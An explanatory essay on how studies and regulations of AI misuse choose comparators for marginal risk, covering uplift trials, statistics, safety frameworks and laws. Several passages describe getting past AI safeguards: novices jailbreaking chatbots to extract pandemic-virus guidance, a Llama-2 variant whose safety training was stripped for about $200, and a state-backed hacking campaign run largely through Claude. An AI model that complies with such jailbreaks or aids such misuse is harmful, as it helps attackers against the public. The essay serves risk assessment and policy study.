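# Choosing Baselines and Comparators in Studies of AI Risk

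## What marginal risk is and where the comparison enters

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model, a release or a policy adds relative to a stated alternative. Absolute risk is the total risk when the model is in use. Researchers apply the two ideas mostly to misuse. Someone who wants to break into a company's network or grow a dangerous virus might get help from a new large language model, but the same person could also search the web, read a textbook or download an older model. The new model's marginal risk depends on which of these alternatives the researcher compares it with, and the chosen alternative is called the comparator.

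An invented example shows how much marginal risk depends on the comparator. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with internet search, 6% with the best open-weight model, and 7% with a new model that a company is about to release. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download, run and modify.) The new model's absolute risk is 7%, and its marginal risk is 5 percentage points compared with search or 1 point compared with the open-weight model.

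All three numbers are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A government that wants to know whether AI has raised the danger needs the 5-point difference. The company deciding whether to release this model needs the 1-point difference, because attackers already have the open-weight model. People who run hospitals or computer networks need the 7% figure, because they face the whole risk regardless of which developer contributed which part.

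The 6% success rate is also hard to undo. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. If the company trains its new model to refuse every request related to the attack, a determined attacker goes back to the open-weight model and still succeeds 6% of the time. The refusals therefore lower the attacker's success rate by at most 1 percentage point. This assumes the attacker can use the open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest ones takes serious hardware and skill. For an attacker who has neither, the realistic alternative is still search, and the new model adds 5 percentage points.

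### The formula

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and marginal risk as the extent to which releasing or deploying a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had used much the same idea two years earlier in a six-step framework for judging open models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn the words into arithmetic. For one route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

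risk = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and the marginal risk is the difference between two such products:

marginal risk = risk with the option − risk under the stated alternative = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attempt. The subscript 1 marks the world with the new model, and 0 marks the world with the comparator. If there are several routes of attack, the total difference is the sum of the differences for each route.

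If the invented example involves 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year with search, $60 million with the open-weight model and $70 million with the new one. The new model therefore adds $10 million a year over the open-weight model, but only if the number of attempts stays at 100. If the new model's ease of use leads to 50 more attempts, the expected damage is 150 × 7% × $10 million, or $105 million, and the marginal risk is $45 million. A study that correctly reported a 1-point difference in the success rate would still miss the $35 million from the extra attempts, which is more than three quarters of the added harm.

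An experiment on human performance usually measures only P, so N and H have to come from somewhere else. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the best AI of late 2025 would change every factor for nine kinds of cyberattack. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor drove the increase across them. The estimates came from nine human experts for one scenario and from language models standing in for experts for the others, and the paper describes the results as illustrative. The dollar figures are therefore not very reliable yet. The finding that the number of attacks and the damage they do can matter as much as their success rate is easier to believe, since it requires only a rough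 sense of how criminals work.

The risk a model adds also depends on how its developer gives people access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's own servers. The factor is lower when only vetted users have access. It can be higher for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safety training. These values are assumptions, but the structure is sensible because two developers could release equally capable models and add quite different amounts of risk.

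Even P is not simple, because an attack usually has several steps and all of them must succeed. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five steps, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the chance at every step to 60% raises that figure to nearly 8%. But if one step, such as getting hold of a restricted material, stays at 1%, the attack cannot succeed more than 1% of the time, however much AI helps with the other four. A study of a single step can therefore understate or overstate how much AI changes the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

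*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence, while a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the totals. Older industries set absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear standard, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly rely instead on measures of what a model can do. Marginal risk cannot replace an absolute limit, because it can be zero at any level of absolute risk.

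Subtracting the risk without AI is of little use for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without language models as its baseline and notes that scenarios of losing control over an AI system have no such baseline. These scenarios cannot happen without AI, so AI accounts for all of their risk, although researchers can still ask whether a new model is worse than the last.

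### Control conditions and baselines

Much of the evidence on P comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign participants by chance to a group that may use the AI or a group that may not, so that on average the groups differ only in what they are allowed to use. The resulting change in performance is the uplift, which can be zero or negative. In misuse studies the participants are often novices, people with little or no training in the field, who stand in for attackers without expertise because real attackers do not sign up for trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who run such studies, describes students and professionals as proxies whose motives and constraints differ from those of the people they stand in for.

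Paskov and colleagues distinguish two terms that other writers often use interchangeably. The control condition is what the comparison group within one study may use, while a baseline is a reference point for interpreting results across studies or over time. In the invented example, suppose a trial gives half its participants the new model and the other half only internet search. Search is the control condition, and the 5-point difference comes from the trial itself. If the 6% for the open-weight model comes from another study, it is a baseline, and subtracting it from 7% is much less reliable. The other study may have had different participants, an easier task or a longer deadline, any of which could account for the 1-point difference.

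The sound way to measure the 1-point difference is to add a third group that uses the open-weight model, but this is expensive because the groups must be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 270 people per group to tell 7% from 2%, and about 9,500 per group to tell 7% from 6%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Trials of that size can detect large effects against a weak comparator, but they have almost no chance of detecting the small differences on which a release decision may depend.

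Contamination occurs when members of a control group that was meant to go without AI use it anyway, and it lowers the measured uplift. If a quarter of the search group in the example used the open-weight model, that group would succeed 3% of the time instead of 2%, and the uplift would appear to be 4 points. One interviewee expected this cheating to be far more common than in drug trials, where a control patient usually cannot get the drug.

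### Points and ratios

A rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of one percentage point and also a doubling. A writer who gives only one of these descriptions can make the same result sound negligible or frightening. In the worked example, the success rate with the new model is 5 percentage points higher than with search, or 3.5 times as high, and 1 point higher than with the open-weight model, an increase of about a sixth.

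In the formula, if attempts and harm per success stay the same, the ratio of success rates is also the ratio of expected harms. The difference in percentage points gives the number of extra successes once the number of attempts is known. A one-point increase means one more successful attack a year if there are 100 attempts, and 10,000 more if there are a million phishing emails. Even a ratio close to 1 can mean a large increase in harm. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model at $500 billion a year of worldwide damage without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. With that anchor, a ratio of 1.01 means an extra $5 billion of damage a year.

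Murray and colleagues report their results as ratios. Their "efficacy uplift" is the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Ratios are useful for comparing very different kinds of attack, but they are unstable when the success rate without AI is near zero. If none of 40 people in a control group succeed and 2 of 40 succeed with AI, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is undefined. If one person in the control group had succeeded by chance, the ratio would be 2. Readers who have both success rates and the group sizes can calculate either measure and see how few successes it might depend on.

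### The comparators in use

Comparators appear in studies and also in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies set out which capabilities trigger which protections. The first ones date from late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between them, the studies and the frameworks use eight main comparators:

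- With no tools, the control group works from its own knowledge, so the model gets credit even for facts that a search engine would have found.
- With internet search, the control group may use the web but no chatbot, which is roughly what an ordinary attacker had before 2023.
- Pre-AI tools include search along with textbooks, specialist software and whatever else existed before capable chatbots, and Anthropic's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in mid-2025, used a fixed 2023 baseline of this sort for its initial assessments.
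- An earlier model, usually the developer's own last release, shows what an upgrade changes.
- Open-weight models represent what anyone can already download, and Microsoft's framework counts them among the available tools against which it measures a new model.
- Competitors' models matter to a company that is considering weaker protections because a rival has them, and Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit references to this comparison in at least six companies' frameworks in October 2025.
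- Unassisted experts are specialists working without AI, whose results show whether a model, or a novice using one, performs at a professional level.
- The human process that an AI system would replace is the natural comparator for ordinary workplace uses, such as the government tender evaluation that Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, take as their case study.

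Lee and colleagues caution that, in that last comparison, often nobody has formally certified the existing process, so finding that the AI is no worse doesn't establish how good the process was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use marginal risk widely but inconsistently, partly because of a real dispute over whether the baseline should stay fixed at the period before capable AI or be updated to include models already available.

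Some thresholds have no comparator. Anterola and colleagues set out the cyberattack thresholds of three developers and found a stated comparator only in Google DeepMind's, which measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The lower one mentions removing "existing bottlenecks", but it doesn't give a date or set of tools that would let an outsider tell which bottlenecks count as existing.

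## Why regulators ask "compared to what?"

A rule can remove only the risk added by the thing it restricts. In the invented example, banning the new model lowers an attacker's success rate only from 7% to 6%, because attackers can still use the open-weight model. If the government had blocked the open-weight model before anyone could download it, the rate would have stayed at 2% instead of rising to 6%. Regulators who know only that the new model gives attackers a 7% chance of success cannot tell how much a ban would reduce the risk.

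US federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules, following Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 circular with a draft revision and found that both encourage a "no-action" baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. A forecast is needed because the world would change even without the rule. If a harm was likely to get worse, under the draft, agencies were to compare the rule with that worse future. OMB adopted a revised circular in 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies that are unsure about the future to use several baselines and compare every option with each. For example,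 a limit on open-weight AI releases would achieve little if foreign developers soon released equally capable models and a lot if they didn't, so an agency considering such a limit could use a baseline for each case.

Export control has a formal test of the same kind, called foreign availability. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, an American product meets the test if buyers in the target country can get a comparable product from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A foreign machine tool doesn't count if it is clearly worse or if its maker can supply only a few. If the product meets the test, the Commerce Department has grounds to lift the control. The president can keep the control for reasons of national security, but the regulations then call for negotiations with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. An open-weight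 model would easily meet the quantity condition, since anyone can copy it, so the argument would be about whether its quality is comparable. Negotiations would also come too late if people had already downloaded the model.

### The pandemic studies of 2023

In AI, the demand for a comparison grew out of a dispute about viruses and downloadable models. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" knowledge serves both legitimate research and weapons.) The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories produce them and suggested ways for someone without laboratory skills to get help.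 Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The third group said it was worried about laboratory leaks and met no refusals.

The students could use search engines on their own devices as well as chatbots during the hour, but no group worked with search alone, so we can't tell from this exercise whether they would have got just as far without a chatbot. Soice and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI can exacerbate catastrophic biological risks, which is a claim about the difference AI makes. In their methods section, they more modestly describe the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, based on what each group reported at the end of the hour. They also conceded that none of the four viruses was an especially likely route to a deliberate pandemic. Smallpox would certainly cause one if someone released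 it, but non-scientists could not make it, and the other three would probably not spread well enough.

Four months later, some of the same researchers ran a larger exercise that did include a comparison. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model. One was Meta's release, with its safety training. The other was a "Spicy" version. Outside developers had removed its safety training, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

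Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer. No participant collected everything needed for a workable plan within one to three hours, although one came very close. All but one participant found the Spicy version much more helpful. Removing the safety training cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million to train a model of that size.

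This comparison shows how much the safety training held back and how cheaply someone could remove it. It cannot show how much either version helped beyond what the internet offered, because every participant could use both versions and the web. Gopal and colleagues also found that Meta's version had the same underlying abilities and would reveal them after laborious jailbreaking. The two versions therefore differed mostly in how much effort it took to use those abilities.

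Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that all this information is already online. They answered that a chatbot saves people from searching through many pages, explains difficult material to non-experts and quickly shows them whether an idea is feasible. Because ease and apparent feasibility affect behaviour, they argued, chatbots raise both the number of attempts and the chance of success in the risk formula. The argument is reasonable, and a group restricted to search would have tested the part about speed. They also thought that open release of the models of the time arguably did not yet do more harm than good, and predicted that open release of future models would, though their experiment couldn't test this prediction.

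### How the studies entered the debate on open models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they could reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from later that year, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed up every citation that bore on biological risk and found that the scientific support traced back largely to the MIT class. Another cited paper left open whether chatbots teach dual-use topics any better than search engines. Anthropic had named a comparator, stating that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor relative to internet access alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing. It had not published the data behind that judgement.

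1a3orn proposed two minimum requirements for anyone who wants to restrict open models because they might help someone build a weapon. The "principle of substitution" is that the model must provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "blocker principle" is that lack of this information must be a real obstacle to building the weapon. Physics textbooks, for example, add little to the risk of nuclear war because the hard part is getting refined uranium. A study with a search-only control group can test the first requirement but not the second. Testing the second requires knowledge of the whole chain of steps, including those that involve materials and laboratory work.

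*Propaganda or Science* was unfair on one point. As a commenter noted, Seger and colleagues had explicitly declined to claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn accepted that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but replied that the paper made factual claims about models indefinitely far in the future while asking for policies that should start soon. Another commenter, who worked at SecureBio, the organisation behind both exercises, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and wanted Gopal's study repeated with a group that had no language model. By the end of 2023, the two sides partly agreed on what the evidence lacked, but still disagreed about what governments should do in the meantime.

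### Six steps and seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues turned the complaint about missing comparisons into a procedure. It has six steps, illustrated here with "spear phishing", in which a criminal writes a personalised email to trick someone into giving up a password or money:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. A lone criminal and an intelligence agency write phishing emails with very different budgets.
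2. Describe the existing risk without open models, such as how much phishing already happens and what it costs.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If filters stop an AI-written email just as often as one written by a person, the model may add little.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
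6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adopt them.

Steps 2 and 3 introduce the comparator, before anyone looks at what the model can do. Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one comparator. A developer choosing between open release and access through its own servers should compare those two options and check how well the server-side protections work, because users can jailbreak closed models too.

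They then applied the six steps to seven studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly attributed to open models, and found six incomplete. The table gives their findings on step 4.

| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | None | Whether the emails get past protections in email services and operating systems |
| Malware | None | Any comparison with the internet or closed models |
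| Disinformation | None | Whether cheap text matters, when distribution probably costs more than writing |
| Pandemic viruses | None | Any comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | More direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Sexual imagery made without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing |

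The study of pandemic viruses, by Gopal and colleagues, fully completed only the first step, naming a clear threat, and partly completed the third. The study of child sexual abuse material shows what a complete analysis needs. It measured how common computer-generated images already were on the forums where people share such material (under 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated), traced most of those images to one family of open models, and explained why existing defences would struggle.

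Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that open models add risk. The audit has limits too. It covered one study for each kind of misuse, whether or not that study set out to make a comparison, so "six of seven" does not estimate how often the wider literature falls short. Several of the auditors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. On the other side, 1a3orn complained that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for almost all of the papers the essay criticised. The audit's reasons are specific enough for readers to check against the studies, and its central finding about Gopal and colleagues' study is plainly right.

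### Two cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues also analyzed two kinds of misuse themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had long used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models this way. Closed models offered no obvious protection, since asking a chatbot to find a flaw is usually legitimate. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama-2 code with a known flaw, both found it. They concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk of open models was low.

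Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. They called the marginal risk of open models considerable and cited incidents in which people had already been harmed. People had made such images before with Photoshop and cruder AI tools, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could fine-tune (further train) an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone with the tuned model could then make images without skill. The developer of a closed model could block such requests, but users of an open model could easily remove the block.

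Even when marginal risk is large, restricting the next model may not help. Capable image models were already on people's laptops and phones, and regulators could not recall them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore looked to action against models tailored to making abusive images and against the distribution of those images. The risk from open image models as a group was large, but one more general-purpose image model would probably have added little. The damage has continued, and modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

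The finding on vulnerability detection is out of date. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched large bodies of code for planted flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws and repaired 43. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude is a closed model, so the episode doesn't measure what open models add. But in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind closed ones, and the more recent essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and treats effective hacking by AI as an established fact.

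The absence of known attacks (step 4) was therefore good evidence in early 2024 but is poor evidence now. The low estimate also rested on an explicit assumption (step 6) that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. The DARPA result gives some support to the idea that AI can help defenders, but a hospital that takes months to install a fix gains little from a system that finds flaws in minutes. Anyone who cites the 2024 conclusion as a reason not to worry about open models and hacking would need to redo the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues expected this when they wrote that the risk would change with capabilities and defences.

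### Comparators in laws and official documents

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on open-weight models, as an executive order of October 2023 had required. The NTIA considered the risks and benefits that open weights add compared with closed models and with other existing technology. By that standard, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency also wanted the government to maintain a portfolio of risk cases and thresholds.

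An international agreement two months earlier had set an absolute standard. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the developer adequately reduced them. A company can keep that promise without comparing its model with anything, and it cannot excuse an intolerable risk by showing that a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

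California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including cases in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company can therefore compare its model with textbooks and ordinary websites, but it can't argue that its model adds no risk because a downloadable model already gives the same answers.

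The exclusion also covers only information. It probably covers a published laboratory protocol but not advice on why a particular user's experiment failed, since no website has that advice in similar form. Gopal and colleagues worried mostly about this kind of tutoring, so the legislators' wording is a partial answer to the "it is all online" argument. Courts have not yet settled how similar information must be to count as "substantially similar."

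The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead applied to deaths, injuries or damage that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". If another person carried out the attack, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm. To apply these causation tests, a court would have to ask what the attacker could have done without the model. But the text named no comparator, so lawyers could argue for web search, an older model or a human accomplice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

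European Union rules compare AI models with other AI models. The AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. The accompanying Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the act, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have either gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple capability tests and have no known differences that could raise the risk.

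The code also uses open models as a baseline for security. Developers normally have to protect a model's weights against theft, but they are exempt if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The exemption covers only security, so developers must still assess the model's risks.

These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a company builds a closed model that is slightly weaker than the best open-weight one but much better than search at guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Under the EU code, the company does not have to protect the weights against theft. Under California's definition, all of the model's help still counts, because the open-weight model is not a permitted comparator. Both results make sense, because stealing the weights would give attackers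 almost nothing new, and a legislature that wants companies to examine dangerous capabilities has little reason to excuse each company because another company's model has the same capability.

### Who has to prove what

Some safety researchers object that the demand for marginal evidence puts the burden of proof on the people who warn. If nobody has run a good controlled study, the evidence of marginal risk is "insufficient", which easily becomes a reason to do nothing. Kapoor and colleagues' advice to governments tends toward this position. They recommend funding research first, then considering further intervention once the uncertainty is lower and if the marginal risks turn out to be large enough. This order is especially dangerous for open weights, because a developer cannot withdraw a released model if the research finds a large marginal risk.

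The research is also difficult because trials need large groups to detect small differences, and the most convincing evidence about biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish. Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs for this second reason. The SecureBio commenter under *Propaganda or Science* argued that researchers in the field hold their views partly because of things they can't share, but admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information has to be exceptionally careful in what it does show, and should pay critics it trusts to examine the rest.

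Others have put the burden on developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study in which AI greatly improved novices' performance, concludes that developers and governments must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards before wide release. Leading companies have sometimes acted on a similar principle. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

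The burden of proof can make a large difference even when everyone accepts the same comparison. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer can judge a trial by whether the average uplift is below the danger threshold, or by whether the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is below it. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with search, 14 of 100 succeed with a new model, and regulators have set the limit at 10 percentage points of uplift. The measured uplift is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 13, so the model passes the first test and fails the second.

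- A regulator who requires proof of harm sees that the interval includes zero, and finds no marginal risk.
- A regulator who looks at the average sees 4 points, which is under the limit, and allows the release.
- A regulator who requires proof of safety sees that the true figure could be 13 points, and asks for a larger trial.

If the measured uplift stayed at 4 points, the developer would need about 225 people in each group to bring the upper end below 10. Whoever bears the burden of proof therefore also has to pay for the missing research.

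The best reply to the objection is that regulators can insist on a comparison and still put the burden of proof on the developer. All three regulators in this example use the same search group. The comparator determines what the evidence should measure, while the burden of proof determines who must produce it and what happens until they do. Without any comparison, regulators could not distinguish a dangerous model from an encyclopedia, which also contains facts that a terrorist could use.

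The dispute over what to do while the evidence is missing depends largely on which mistakes people can undo. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one reader proposed temporary regulation while researchers carried out better studies. If a government restricts a harmless model, it can lift the restriction later, but nobody can take back a harmful model's weights once they are released. 1a3orn agreed that truly temporary rules would be much less worrying, but expected regulators to tighten them over time. That expectation has some basis in how risk-averse agencies behave. It is a good reason to write an expiry date into the rule, but a weaker reason to release a model first and investigate later when the possible harm is a pandemic. The case for waiting for evidence before regulating is stronger for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw or restrict it within hours.

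Gopal and colleagues proposed an alternative to both defaults. Developers who release a model's weights, or fail to protect them from theft, would be liable for catastrophes the model contributed to, no matter who carried out the attack, and would have to buy insurance. Better testing would reduce the insurer's uncertainty and lower the premium, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. One commenter objected that insured developers would attract lawsuits whether or not they were at fault, since the policy would show both that they knew of a risk and that someone could pay. To set a fair premium, insurers would also have to estimate how much the release adds to what attackers can already do, which is the same problem regulators face now.

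## Trials of planning and computer tasks against internet search

In most controlled trials of AI misuse, researchers give all participants the same task, such as drafting an attack plan or answering laboratory questions on a computer. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use one or more AI models. Experts then score the work, ideally "blinded", meaning that they don't know which group produced which answer.

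The AI group keeps internet access because a real attacker would have both. People who find the chatbot useless can go back to searching, so a large negative uplift is unlikely. A small negative uplift usually comes from chance or from time wasted on bad answers. Only the scorers can be blinded, since participants know whether they have a chatbot. Participants in these trials never handle dangerous material, so the results cover planning, research and simulated hacking but not whether anyone could carry out the plan.

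### Four trials from 2023 and 2024

RAND, an American research institute, tested two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It asked 12 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and the first chatbot, and one had the internet and the second chatbot. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Because an attack needs both workable biology and workable operations, a plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its scores for the two, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology would score 3, compared with 5 under an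 ordinary average.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. No plan came close to the range the judges considered workable.

Results from three extra teams suggested that the choice of people mattered more than the chatbot. Two teams without much experience of biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having AI. A team skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the best result, but its chat logs showed that the biology in its plan came mostly from careful reading of published papers. That score is also slightly high, because only four experts judged the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

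The first chatbot refused so many questions that its teams often went back to Google. The trial therefore measured chatbots with their safety training in place, and cannot show what the same models would have added without it. The control group also had only four teams, and one of them spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the group's lowest score. Without that team, the control average would have been 3.70 and the chatbots' apparent disadvantage would have nearly doubled.

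OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and shorter tasks. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Blinded experts scored the answers from 1 to 10.

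GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Answers also became more complete by similar amounts, although OpenAI suspected that this was partly because chatbot answers are long, while people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. GPT-4 did not save time. The experts' larger gain doesn't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safety training. Neither version could browse the web.

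OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. If researchers run 20 tests at the usual 5% level, on average one will look significant by chance, so the correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction guards against researchers who try many comparisons and report whichever one works, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. This objection is sound, but some of his other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus called this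 a fourfold increase, but the ratio depends on only five people, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. He also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if the tasks were independent. But the same people did all five, so one unusually able group could have produced the whole pattern. Most likely, GPT-4 without refusals helped experts in the trial a little with finding and writing down information.

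Meta ran two tests of Llama 3, the open-weight model it released in July 2024. The first, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), had 62 participants, all Meta employees and half of them security experts. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge using search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using both search engines and Llama 3. The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change was statistically significant.

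This trial compared each person's second hour with their first instead of using a separate control group, a design that needs fewer people. But participants may have done better in the second hour just because they had practised, or worse because the session ran into their next meeting. Wan and colleagues mention both possibilities and acknowledge that the test could detect only large effects.

Meta's second test covered chemical and biological attacks. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious attack plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. Meta gave the model more resources than OpenAI had given GPT-4, including web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans and found no significant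 uplift from either size of Llama 3, or for either type of weapon. Meta reported checking beforehand that the sample was large enough, but its account of the test doesn't give the number of teams or their scores.

### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

Many readers treated these results as evidence that the risk was low. A newsletter summarised OpenAI's trial under the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and called the additional risk negligible. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in parts of the RAND report, where they noted that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful and recommended watching later models.

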